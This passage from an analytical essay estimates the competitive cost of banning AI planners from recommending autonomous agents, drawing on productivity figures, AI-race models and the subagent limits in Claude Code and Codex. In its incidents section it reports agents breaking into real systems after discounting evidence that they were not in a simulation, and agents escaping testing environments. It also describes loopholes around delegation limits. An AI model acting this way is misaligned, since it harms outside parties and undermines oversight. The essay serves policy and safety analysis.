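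The wide ban would be hardest on people who can't program. One of Anthropic's examples is a lawyer who builds a script to flag missing clauses across a folder of contracts. In sessions that produced code, people outside software occupations reached a verified success 29% of the time, compared with 34% for people in software, where verification meant evidence such as passing tests. The narrow and middle bans would let a planner suggest the lawyer's script. Under the wide ban, a programmer could write it without the planner's help, but the lawyer would probably have to read every contract.

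### AI research

The ban would hurt AI developers most if it slowed their own research. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gave a lower figure in June.

The narrow ban would allow nearly all coding, because writing code is not the same as building an agent. The middle ban would rule out much more, because much of what a software company makes is meant to run unattended, including the programs that serve its models to customers all day. A planner that could never recommend such a program would be almost useless for designing the company's products, even if it were excellent at analysing experiments.

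A second figure from Anthropic measures something closer to autonomy. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee its actions and how they allocate computing power. By the first measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

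*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how people did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated that work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. None of the work was fully autonomous, but over 90% was at least a collaboration between people and AI.

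A strict narrow ban would stop a planner from recommending the delegation behind the 26%. Anthropic could avoid the ban by having a person approve every action, since the system would then no longer be an agent. But IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August. At one second each, approving them would take about 278,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 1,700 people. Automatic monitors do most of this checking now. They flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination, and people review about 50.

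EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's November figures on how often its researchers' agents finish a task without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems and 25% when writing code for running and serving models.

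The ban would therefore cover some of the work that agents do best. An agent that watches a training run overnight is much like the one that watches product pages, and even the narrow ban would forbid a planner from recommending it as a permanent arrangement. The narrow ban allows code for serving models, which is ordinary programming, but agents fail at it three times out of four without help.

OpenAI's researchers also run many agents at once. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an average of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four simultaneous agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) includes subagents in its count of simultaneous agents, so a ban on subagents would probably affect some of this use too.

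All these figures describe agents that people decided to use. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its researchers' agents produced. Plans are short, so that fraction understates their importance, but the finding fits the company's statement that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. If researchers already know that they want an agent to watch a training run, they lose nothing by using a planner that can't suggest one. The ban matters more once they ask the planner to design the whole research programme.

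The Next Web describes an Anthropic test of how well Claude chooses the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In another Anthropic experiment, nine agents working in parallel closed 97% of a performance gap on a research problem, while two people closed 23% in a week. Unlike the ablations of subagents, this experiment compares agents with people, which is the comparison relevant to the narrow ban. However, the agents outnumbered the people, and they could check their ideas against a score, which many research questions don't have.

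### How much faster the work goes

The amount of code and the number of agents don't measure progress. Researchers could measure it better by following the same developers as they switched from code completion, where software suggests the next few lines while a person types, to agents that carry out whole tasks. A comparison group would switch later, so that researchers could separate the effect of agents from that of better models or easier work.

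The AI companies' before-and-after figures have no such comparison group. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, conducted 53 long interviews and examined their use of Claude Code. It concluded that AI was radically changing software developers' work, but self-reports don't measure the size of the change. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign, so part of the rise from 23% to 46% may come from better delegation. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since January 2025, but they also had much more computing power.

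The best estimate of the overall effect comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Rundown AI). METR was confident that growth in computing didn't explain the acceleration and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

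On those figures, the pace without AI assistance would be 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the old one, so AI makes progress about 1.9 ÷ 1.18 = 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. But according to Lorica, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models, and the same arithmetic then gives a speed-up of only 1.3. Outsiders can't easily settle which figure is better because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

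OpenAI asked 101 researchers what they would give up to keep access to their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, a team of ten that would give up four people to keep its agents must believe that agents make each person at least 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 times as productive. The true figure is probably lower, because research also depends on computing power, so losing four people would reduce the team's output by less than 40%. The question was also hypothetical.

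The two estimates are close, but they come from different companies and measure different things, so the agreement may be luck. They are more useful as upper limits on the slowdown from the ban, because they concern the loss of all AI assistance or all frontier coding agents, whereas the ban removes only certain recommendations. Even if a developer accepted a strict narrow ban and its researchers stopped using agents altogether, they would still have AI that answers questions and writes scripts. The developer would lose less than the full speed-up, though even a modest loss can matter if research speed compounds.

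### Organizations as the slow step

Anthropic's engineers contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the securities filing, yet its models are improving only about twice as fast. Code output is easy to increase, and much of the added code may not matter, but the gap also suggests that something other than writing code now limits progress. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as Amdahl's law would predict.

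Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. If they are right, the ban is a smaller competitive disadvantage in practice than in tests, because a test measures what automation can do as soon as it is available, while a firm may take years to make use of it.

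Suppose the firm with the product pages needs 40 weeks to retrain its staff, agree who is responsible for errors and connect the monitoring agent to its systems. The agent would save $3,500 a week compared with the nightly script, or $182,000 over a full year, but it would run for only 12 weeks of the first year and save $42,000. The narrow ban would therefore cost the firm less than a quarter of the loss estimated from a test in that year. In the second year the ban would cost the full $182,000, so slow adoption only postpones most of the loss.

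Stein's data offer some evidence of slow adoption outside the software industry. Tools for business management, finance and customer service make up 18% of the published tools, but their servers receive only 5% of downloads. However, the download counts overrepresent programmers and probably miss firms that connect such tools through a chatbot's own menu.

The argument is weakest for AI companies. Claude went from leading under 1% of Anthropic's research work to leading 26% in six months, which suggests that organizational delay did little to slow adoption there. New firms can also organize themselves around agents from the start. A developer that accepted the ban might therefore lose few ordinary customers at first but still fall behind rivals in research.

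People also reduce the loss by adapting to restrictions. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments because of concerns about its hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that the computing power assigned to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. About 85% of the lost computing power was reassigned to other models, so the total hardly changed. A count of cancelled Astra experiments would have greatly overstated the effect on activity. It might have overstated the effect on progress by less, since researchers presumably had reasons for using Astra.

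### The 2026 incidents and net cost

The costs described so far are gross costs. To estimate the net cost, we can use the unusually large amount of evidence from 2026 about what agents do when something goes wrong.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that they had discounted evidence that they weren't and pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide what they did. OpenAI discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and paused some training. According to EconoTimes, California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments.

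The ban would not have prevented these incidents, because developers started the agents themselves to train or test them, and no planner had to recommend it. A developer that sells agents has to test them even if its planners are forbidden to propose one. Better isolation from the internet would have helped. So would a rule against building agents at all, but that rule would have a much higher competitive cost than any version of the ban. On this evidence alone, there is no avoided harm to subtract from the ban's gross cost, so its net cost is the same.

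Extending the ban from a planner's proposals to an agent's own actions would cover slightly more cases, since an agent that breaks into a system could leave programs running there. But the rule would have to hold even when the agent is mistaken about its situation, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation may decide that a rule about real systems doesn't apply.

The incidents do raise the estimated chance that agents recommended by planners would cause harm. In the product-pages example, the monitoring agent saves $3,500 a week and a disaster costs $200,000, so the narrow ban saves money on average once the chance of a disaster exceeds 1.75% a week. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's live monitors blocked about one in every 47,000 agent actions in August. The monitoring agent reads 10,000 pages a day, or 50,000 in a working week. If each page counts as one action and the same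 rate applies, Anthropic's monitors would block about one of its actions a week.

A firm without such monitors would then be better off under the ban if more than about one in 60 of those actions would have wrecked its prices. Reading product pages is safer than most of what Anthropic's agents do, so the real rate is probably lower. The firm could also keep the agent and buy a monitor, which would be cheaper if the monitor catches most disasters.

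Lawsuits such as California's may give firms more reason to consider the harm their agents do to outsiders. But the incidents provide little evidence about Armstrong's fear of subagents that keep running after an off switch is used, because OpenAI could still shut down the service the agents ran on when it found its infrastructure compromised.

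## Models of when competitors keep a costly limit

A developer that knows how much the ban weakens its competitive position still has to guess what its rivals will do. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of this kind of choice. Most include a precaution that makes a developer safer but less likely to win. The ban can be treated as such a precaution, though none of the models is about planners.

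### Racing to the Precipice

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

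A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The team gets 1 − e if a rival's AI works instead, where e, called enmity, runs from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader buys safety s, the follower can overtake it only by accepting a safety level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower overtakes if

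s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, while a lead of zero results in no safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know even that. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

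| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A larger μ lowers the risk because skill then matters more than cutting corners. More enmity between teams raises the risk. So does having more teams, except when μ is large and teams know only their own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win against many others. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because teams that know they are weak take risks to make up for it, and teams that know a rival is close take risks to stay ahead.

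In this model, a leader whose lead lets it give up 0.3 of its score for safety must divide that amount among the ban, testing, monitoring and everything else that slows it down. If the ban lowers the score by 0.2 and adds only 0.1 of safety, the leader would do better to give up the 0.2 for other precautions. Even a developer that cares a great deal about safety may therefore reject the ban.

The model assumes a single winner and a single moment of danger, whereas firms that sell planning software compete side by side for years. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms but still assumes that one of them wins the race. For ordinary planning software, e is probably well below 1, since a firm can survive a rival's success.

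### When luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, however narrow the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. In their model of two states, a state's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the winner is random, and as m grows, the model turns into the earlier one.

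Suppose two developers have equal scores and one accepts a ban that lowers its score by 0.1. Its chance of winning falls from 50% to 48% if m is 1, to 27% if m is 10, and to under 1% if m is 50. The same ban can therefore make little difference or almost guarantee a loss, depending on how reliably a small advantage decides the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in the early stages of a technology, when nobody knows which approach will work, and higher once the remaining steps are clear.

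Luck also changes how information affects danger. At high decisiveness and high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find, as the earlier model did, that it's more dangerous for states to know each other's capabilities than only their own. But in their main example, knowing only their own becomes more dangerous once decisiveness (m) falls below about 6. Rivals that discover they are level no longer gain much by cutting safety, while those that discover they are far apart still compete less.

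Historical cases suggest that mistaken beliefs about rivals matter as much as the facts. In the late 1950s, the United States Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. In the same way, a state could abandon its ban on AI planners building autonomous components if it wrongly suspects that its rival is ignoring the ban.

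In one extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's work cause disasters too. This is closer to the case of the ban, since components recommended by a second-placed planner could certainly cause disasters. Each state in this extension gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. With full enmity, an equal split of responsibility and no information about capabilities, each state chooses half as much safety as when only the winner's choice matters, unless it was already at the maximum.

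The models and the available experiment differ on which competitor takes risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a lagging state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable. But people who played a simplified AI race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. Unsafe development gave those players a way to catch up, whereas a state that is hopelessly behind gains nothing from recklessness. The developer most likely to drop the ban is probably one that is slightly behind and believes dropping it would close the gap.

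### Whether rivals follow

Several models from 2026 describe how developers respond when they see a competitor hold back. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and the share spent on speed grows with the number of firms. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect the technology to do more harm than good, because a disaster would hit them whether or not they took part. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that can convincingly commit to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too.

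Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less encouraging. Each lab in this model decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It weighs one more month of delay against the reduction in cumulative hazard, roughly the chance of catastrophe, that the month would bring. A common rule for all labs would accept the month if the reduction exceeded r, the monthly discount rate. A lab on its own accepts it only if the reduction exceeds

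N × r + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term has an N in it because each lab counts only its own share of the danger. With three labs and Gan's illustrative figures, the common rule's threshold is 0.25% a month and the single lab's is 8.3%. Nearly all of the difference comes from competition for the prize.

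If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if the rule binds everyone. The 75% is an assumption rather than a forecast, but the comparison shows that a lab slowing alone may reduce the risk much less than a common rule would.

Rivals don't always slow down when one lab does. In Gan's model with N labs, a small act of restraint by one lab makes the others slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each lab keeps whoever wins, and speed up if it is less. With two labs, the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down, but with four, the prize has to be more than eight times that value. A developer in a crowded market therefore can't assume that its rivals will follow its example.

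The ban might not slow the developer that adopts it. Gan tests a rule that raises every lab's safety research from 5% of its computing power to 25% but does not limit speed. In response, the labs raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. If the ban makes planners safer in a similar way, developers may give up some of the extra safety to go faster.

### What changes when rivals can respond over time

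In most of the models so far, competitors choose once, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

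The result depends on the effective hazard rate, which summarises the danger of racing. If this rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, universal racing is no longer an equilibrium, and firms that start level can keep to a safe pace. Between these thresholds, both outcomes are possible, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

One of their examples has g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard rate is 0.9. Two level firms each get a payoff of 0.40 if both keep to the safe pace and 0.345 if both race. A firm with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down for a while and its rival never does. So a firm loses little by trying restraint alone, compared with what it gains if its rival also slows down.

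Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, while Armstrong and colleagues find that information about rivals' progress is dangerous. These findings seem to conflict because the models allow different numbers of moves. In a race with one decision, a team that learns its rival is close can only cut its own safety. In a longer race, a firm that sees its rival cheat can respond, and expecting that response deters cheating. The ban would operate for years, so the longer race is probably the better guide.

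In other respects, these models fit a pause better than the ban. Safety increases with time in both Fudenberg and Koh's model and the one in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *Strategic Preemption* assumes two identical players and a fixed rate of learning about safety. Players in these models cannot gain extra safety by giving up some usefulness, which is what a developer does when it accepts the ban.

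Many arguments about competition between states use a simpler model, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this model, arguing that racing also endangers the racer and makes opponents more likely to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the two camps disagree about whether the hazard is below the lower threshold. Officials may not estimate this hazard calmly, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

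### One-off losses and slower growth

Most of these models use a single number for the disadvantage of safety, but a limit can disadvantage a developer in two ways, and *To regulate or not* (2019) includes both. Safe developers pay a cost that unsafe ones avoid, and they take longer over each step of the race. The difference becomes large over time.

Suppose a developer's capability starts at 100 and grows by 10% a month without the ban. One version of the ban immediately lowers capability by 20% but doesn't change its growth rate, while another only slows growth to 8% a month.

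| Month | No ban | One-off loss of 20% | Growth of 8% | Gap from slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 100 | none |
| 12 | 314 | 251 | 252 | 20% |
| 24 | 985 | 788 | 634 | 36% |
| 36 | 3,091 | 2,473 | 1,597 | 48% |

A developer that takes the one-off loss stays about 2.3 months behind. The slower developer is also about 2.3 months behind after one year, but 4.6 months behind after two and 6.9 after three. A one-year trial therefore can't distinguish the two cases by their final levels.

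The ban causes a one-off loss if it restricts only what the planner recommends to customers. Its recommendations are then worth less than a rival's by a fairly steady amount, as with the firm that has to use a nightly script instead of a monitoring agent. The ban slows growth if the developer's own researchers have to follow it, because each generation of models helps to build the next. The human steps in the Amdahl calculation are most harmful in that kind of work. A one-off loss can also slow growth if losing customers leaves the developer with less money for chips or fewer records to train on.

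A developer could avoid the slower growth by exempting its own researchers from the ban. That would make the ban much easier to keep, but the people working on the most powerful systems would still have autonomous components.

The 8% figure is probably too pessimistic. A drop from 10% to 8% is a slowdown by a factor of 1.25, and METR's figures for Anthropic implied that all AI assistance together sped up progress by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6. The ban would remove only part of that assistance. Slower developers can also copy faster ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that several leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were roughly two to six months behind the best closed models at release. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and in 2026 Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Amazon Ergo 175 days. Developers with fewer resources have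 evidently not fallen behind without limit, so a restricted developer might also settle at a steady distance behind its competitors.

### A condition for keeping the ban

A developer that looks only at its own interests keeps the ban if it loses less in revenue and market position than it saves in harm to itself. Two kinds of harm count. The first, D, is harm that the developer would have to answer for because its own planner proposed the component, such as damages or a ruined reputation. The second, C, is harm that would hit it whichever planner was responsible, such as a disaster that shuts down the whole industry. If L is the loss of revenue and position, and z is the share of refused components that users get elsewhere, the developer keeps the ban if

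L < D + (1 − z) × C

The ban prevents none of the second kind of harm if every refused customer gets the same component from somebody else.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer advises 1,000 firms like the one with the product pages and charges each $200 a week. The narrow ban drives away 300 of them, so L is $60,000 a week, ignoring what it costs to serve them. Each monitoring agent has a 1 in 100 chance per week of causing a $200,000 loss, as in the earlier example. The expected harm from 1,000 agents is therefore $2 million a week, and the developer keeps the ban if it would otherwise have to pay for more than 3% of that harm.

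A small share of the liability is enough to make the developer keep the ban, because the developer collects only $200 a week for advice that can save a firm thousands. But if the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm falls to $20,000 a week, and the developer drops the ban even if it is liable for all of the harm.

**Liability** raises D. In the first case, a law making developers pay a tenth of the damage would be more than enough. Courts might struggle to assign even that share, because the customer built the agent and could have ignored the plan. Liability also works badly for the largest disasters, since a developer can't pay more than it owns.

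**Insurance** replaces a rare loss with a regular premium. If an insurer charges $100,000 a week to cover a planner without the ban and $30,000 to cover one with it, the developer keeps the ban because the $70,000 saving exceeds the revenue lost to the ban. If the insurer charges the same for both, insurance gives the developer a reason to drop the ban, because the developer no longer bears the harm that the ban would have prevented.

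Customer demand for safety lowers L. If 200 cautious firms join because the planner never recommends agents, the developer loses only $20,000 a week. These firms may be hard to attract with a promise about what a planner will not recommend, unless they have seen a rival's advice go wrong.

A large lead also lowers L. Suppose the planner's other advice is worth $5,000 a week more to each firm than the best rival's. The ban reduces that advantage to $1,500, so no firm has a reason to leave. This is the same effect as the leader's purchase of Δ/e in the first model, and it lasts only as long as the lead does.

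A verified agreement changes both sides of the condition. Because customers have fewer places to go, L falls. So does z, which means the ban prevents more of the shared harm. A law could have the same effect, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislating other limits on leading developers. A promise among developers is weaker. In Gan's model, a lab that has agreed to the common pace always gains by speeding up again, and a secret advance improves its odds even if every other lab complies.

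### Where refused users can go

A user who is refused an agent-building plan may need only a few minutes to get one elsewhere. The obvious alternative is another closed planner whose developer hasn't accepted the ban. Open-weight models are harder to deal with, because no agreement among the leading companies covers copies that people already have. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also remove the guardrails from such models. They could remove the ban in the same way.

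On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 at four months. The gap is wider in hacking, at six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. All these comparisons use released models, and the leading companies may have better ones they keep private.

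A few months make little difference for most of these components. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open and closed models can both do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. Designing a nightly script or an agent that watches product pages surely falls within that limit. For such components, the ban protects only people who would not have thought of automation or would not bother to ask again. There may be many of them, but nobody has measured z.

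The gap between closed and open-weight models matters more for components that only the newest models can design. If every closed developer kept the ban, users would have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up, which currently takes three to six months. That might be long enough to prepare defences against a dangerous kind of agent, but not to prevent people from building it.

Easy substitution also makes the ban cheaper for the developer. A customer can take a 40-step plan from the restricted planner and ask an open-weight model how to automate step 31, so the developer keeps its fee and the customer still gets an agent. Because L and the avoided harm shrink together, a ban that developers find easy to keep may hardly change what people build.

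Open models can reduce the incentive to race. Gan shows that if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real releases come late and leave much out, so some of the incentive remains. Even with full and immediate publication, the result applies only to how fast labs move, and anyone could still remove the ban from a published model.

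### Checking compliance

An agreement on the ban would need some way to catch cheats. A large data center is visible from the air and uses a lot of electricity, so outsiders can tell that it exists. But a plan is a few pages of text sent from a developer's computers to a customer who wants it, and neither the developer nor the customer has any reason to report a forbidden component.

Inspectors could pose as customers. If a planner breaks the ban in one plan out of 100, about 300 test requests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. If it does so in one out of 1,000, inspectors need about 3,000 requests for the same chance. They could easily send that many but would have difficulty judging the plans they received. An inspector who wrongly flags 1% of innocent plans would raise about 30 false alarms among those 3,000, alongside about three real violations. Because there is so little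 agreement on what counts as an agent, a developer could plausibly dispute most of the flagged plans.

A planner can also technically comply with the ban while budgeting too few hours for people to do the work by hand. Inspectors could instead look for components in use, since an agent that runs all day leaves records with the suppliers of its model and computers. Those records show that the agent exists but not who suggested it.

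How quickly inspectors catch a cheat matters as much as whether they do. Suppose a developer gains $30 million a month by secretly dropping the ban. When the others find out, the agreement collapses, leaving the developer worse off by $5 million a month for the next two years, or $120 million in total. Ignoring interest, cheating pays if it stays hidden for more than four months. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that at intermediate levels of danger, restraint survives only if the delay in detection is below some limit. If the danger is high enough, restraint survives any delay, and if it is low enough, restraint fails even with immediate detection.

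They suggest shortening the delay with evaluators who work inside the companies, such as METR's. To check compliance with the ban, these evaluators would need to read a random sample of real plans, including those given to the developer's own researchers. A developer would gain the most from breaking the ban in its own research, and it could give its researchers an unrestricted planner while its public planner passed every outside test. A company may also admit evaluators and then redact their best evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's, so a rival deciding whether to keep its own ban would have to trust the evaluators' conclusions without seeing that evidence.

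## Limits that AI developers have set, kept and dropped

No AI developer appears to have adopted any version of the ban. The closest rules in real products limit whether an agent may start other agents. These rules restrict agents carrying out tasks, not planners giving advice, so they provide little evidence of what customers would pay for forbidden plans. They are better evidence of what developers do when a limit becomes a hindrance.

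### Agents that start agents

Claude Code once barred subagents from starting subagents. In March 2026, Anthropic told developers who build on the same software that "Subagents cannot spawn their own subagents", and that they should leave the Agent tool, which starts agents, out of a subagent's list of tools. Anthropic's stated reason was to prevent infinite nesting, according to the old documentation quoted in Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*.

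Anthropic lifted the bar on June 9, 2026, and allowed chains of up to five levels below the main conversation. It set the cap "to prevent runaway concurrent trees" (Anthropic, 2026). If every agent starts four others, a tree with one level has 4 subagents, a tree with three levels has 84 (4 + 16 + 64), and a tree with five levels has 1,364.

The July version of Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* suggests using nesting for a reviewer that starts a separate verifier for each problem it finds. Only the reviewer's summary reaches the main conversation. Before nesting was allowed, the main agent would have had to start the verifiers itself and read all their reports.

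Over the next two months, Anthropic kept changing the limits:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Levels of subagents allowed by default |
|---|---|---|
| March | Subagents can't start subagents | 1 |
| June 9 | Nesting allowed | 5 |
| July 17 | At most 200 subagents per session | 5 |
| July 21 | Nesting off by default; at most 20 subagents at once | 1 |
| July 24 | Nesting on again | 3 |
| August 7 | Limit of 200 per session removed | 3 |
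| Late November | Limits of three levels and 20 at once still in place | 3 |

Anthropic (2026) wrote in its changelog that the new cap of 200 was meant to stop "runaway delegation loops", and the new cap of 20 to keep one message from starting an unlimited number of background agents. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) listed the end of nesting as a breaking change, one that can stop customers' existing setups from working.

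Anthropic reversed that change three days later without giving a reason in the changelog. It released Claude Opus 5 the same day and may have trusted the new model with more delegation, or customers may have complained. The reason for dropping the cap of 200 is clearer. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) says customers benefit because long-running sessions no longer refuse new subagents.

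The first ban on nesting lasted for months, while the second lasted three days. During the first ban, nobody had built anything that relied on nesting, so customers had nothing to lose. This suggests that developers would find a ban on agents in plans easier to keep if their planners had it from the start than if they added it after customers had come to depend on those agents.

Anthropic's stated reasons all concern waste, not Armstrong's worry about subagents that survive an off switch. Each subagent's requests to the model count towards the customer's usage limits, so an accidental tree of 1,364 agents could use up the customer's allowance. A cap on the tree also makes the agents easier to supervise, but Anthropic could justify it without that benefit.

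### What customers can forbid for themselves

Customers can set a stricter rule, according to the November version of Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. They can deny the Agent tool in their settings, which prevents Claude from delegating to any subagent. They can also block particular subagents, or set the maximum depth to 1, which allows subagents but turns off nesting.

A developer that offers a limit as an optional setting loses almost no business to rivals, because customers who dislike the limit leave it off. The setting therefore protects only customers who already worry about delegation, and it does little to prevent harm to outsiders.

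Denying one tool also leaves other routes open. Claude Code can run commands, and a command can start a separate copy of it, so a customer who wants no delegation at all would have to block that route too. Anthropic corrected its own documentation on a similar point. One November version described a subagent with a command line but no editing tools as unable to edit files. By late November, Anthropic had changed this to explain that the subagent "can still change files" through the command line.

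The limit of 20 has gaps as well. It applies when Claude starts a subagent with the Agent tool, but a resumed subagent counts toward the total without being checked against the limit, so the total can rise above 20. Sessions in ultracode mode are exempt, and teams of agents have their own limits. Anthropic has closed at least one loophole in the depth limit. Since June or July, a background subagent has kept the depth at which it started, so resuming it directly from the main conversation no longer allows an extra level.

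One restriction on subagents resembles the middle ban. Claude Code withholds the tool for scheduling a later wake-up from ordinary subagents, even if the customer includes it in a subagent's definition, so they can't use it to arrange their own next run. However, agents working in a team keep scheduling tools, and a subagent with a command line may be able to schedule a job through the operating system.

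### Codex and OpenClaw

OpenAI's Codex had stricter defaults. In March, *Codex CLI Subagents* (Vaughan, 2026) reported that support for multiple agents was experimental and off by default. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives a default depth of 1, which means the main agent can start subagents but those subagents can't start more. It also gives a default maximum of six agents at once. Customers can change both numbers.

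OpenAI also limited who could decide to delegate. Codex started subagents only when the user's message explicitly asked for them, and instructions stored with a project couldn't override this. In June 2026, OpenAI added a "proactive" mode, in which Codex delegates whenever it judges that subagents would be useful, though the limits on depth and on the number of simultaneous agents still applied. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes both modes.

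On a later page that also covers ChatGPT Work, OpenAI limits this freedom to a setting called Ultra, available only to eligible accounts. At other settings, users who want parallel work still have to ask for subagents. OpenAI therefore keeps the rule that a person must make the decision as the default, but drops it in its most powerful setting. A developer could treat the middle ban the same way, by requiring a person to start each script in the ordinary product and selling unattended scripts to customers who want them.

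Other products allow deeper nesting. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* lists five levels as both the default and the maximum. Willison (2026) observed in March that coding agents now widely support subagents, so customers also have plenty of alternatives.

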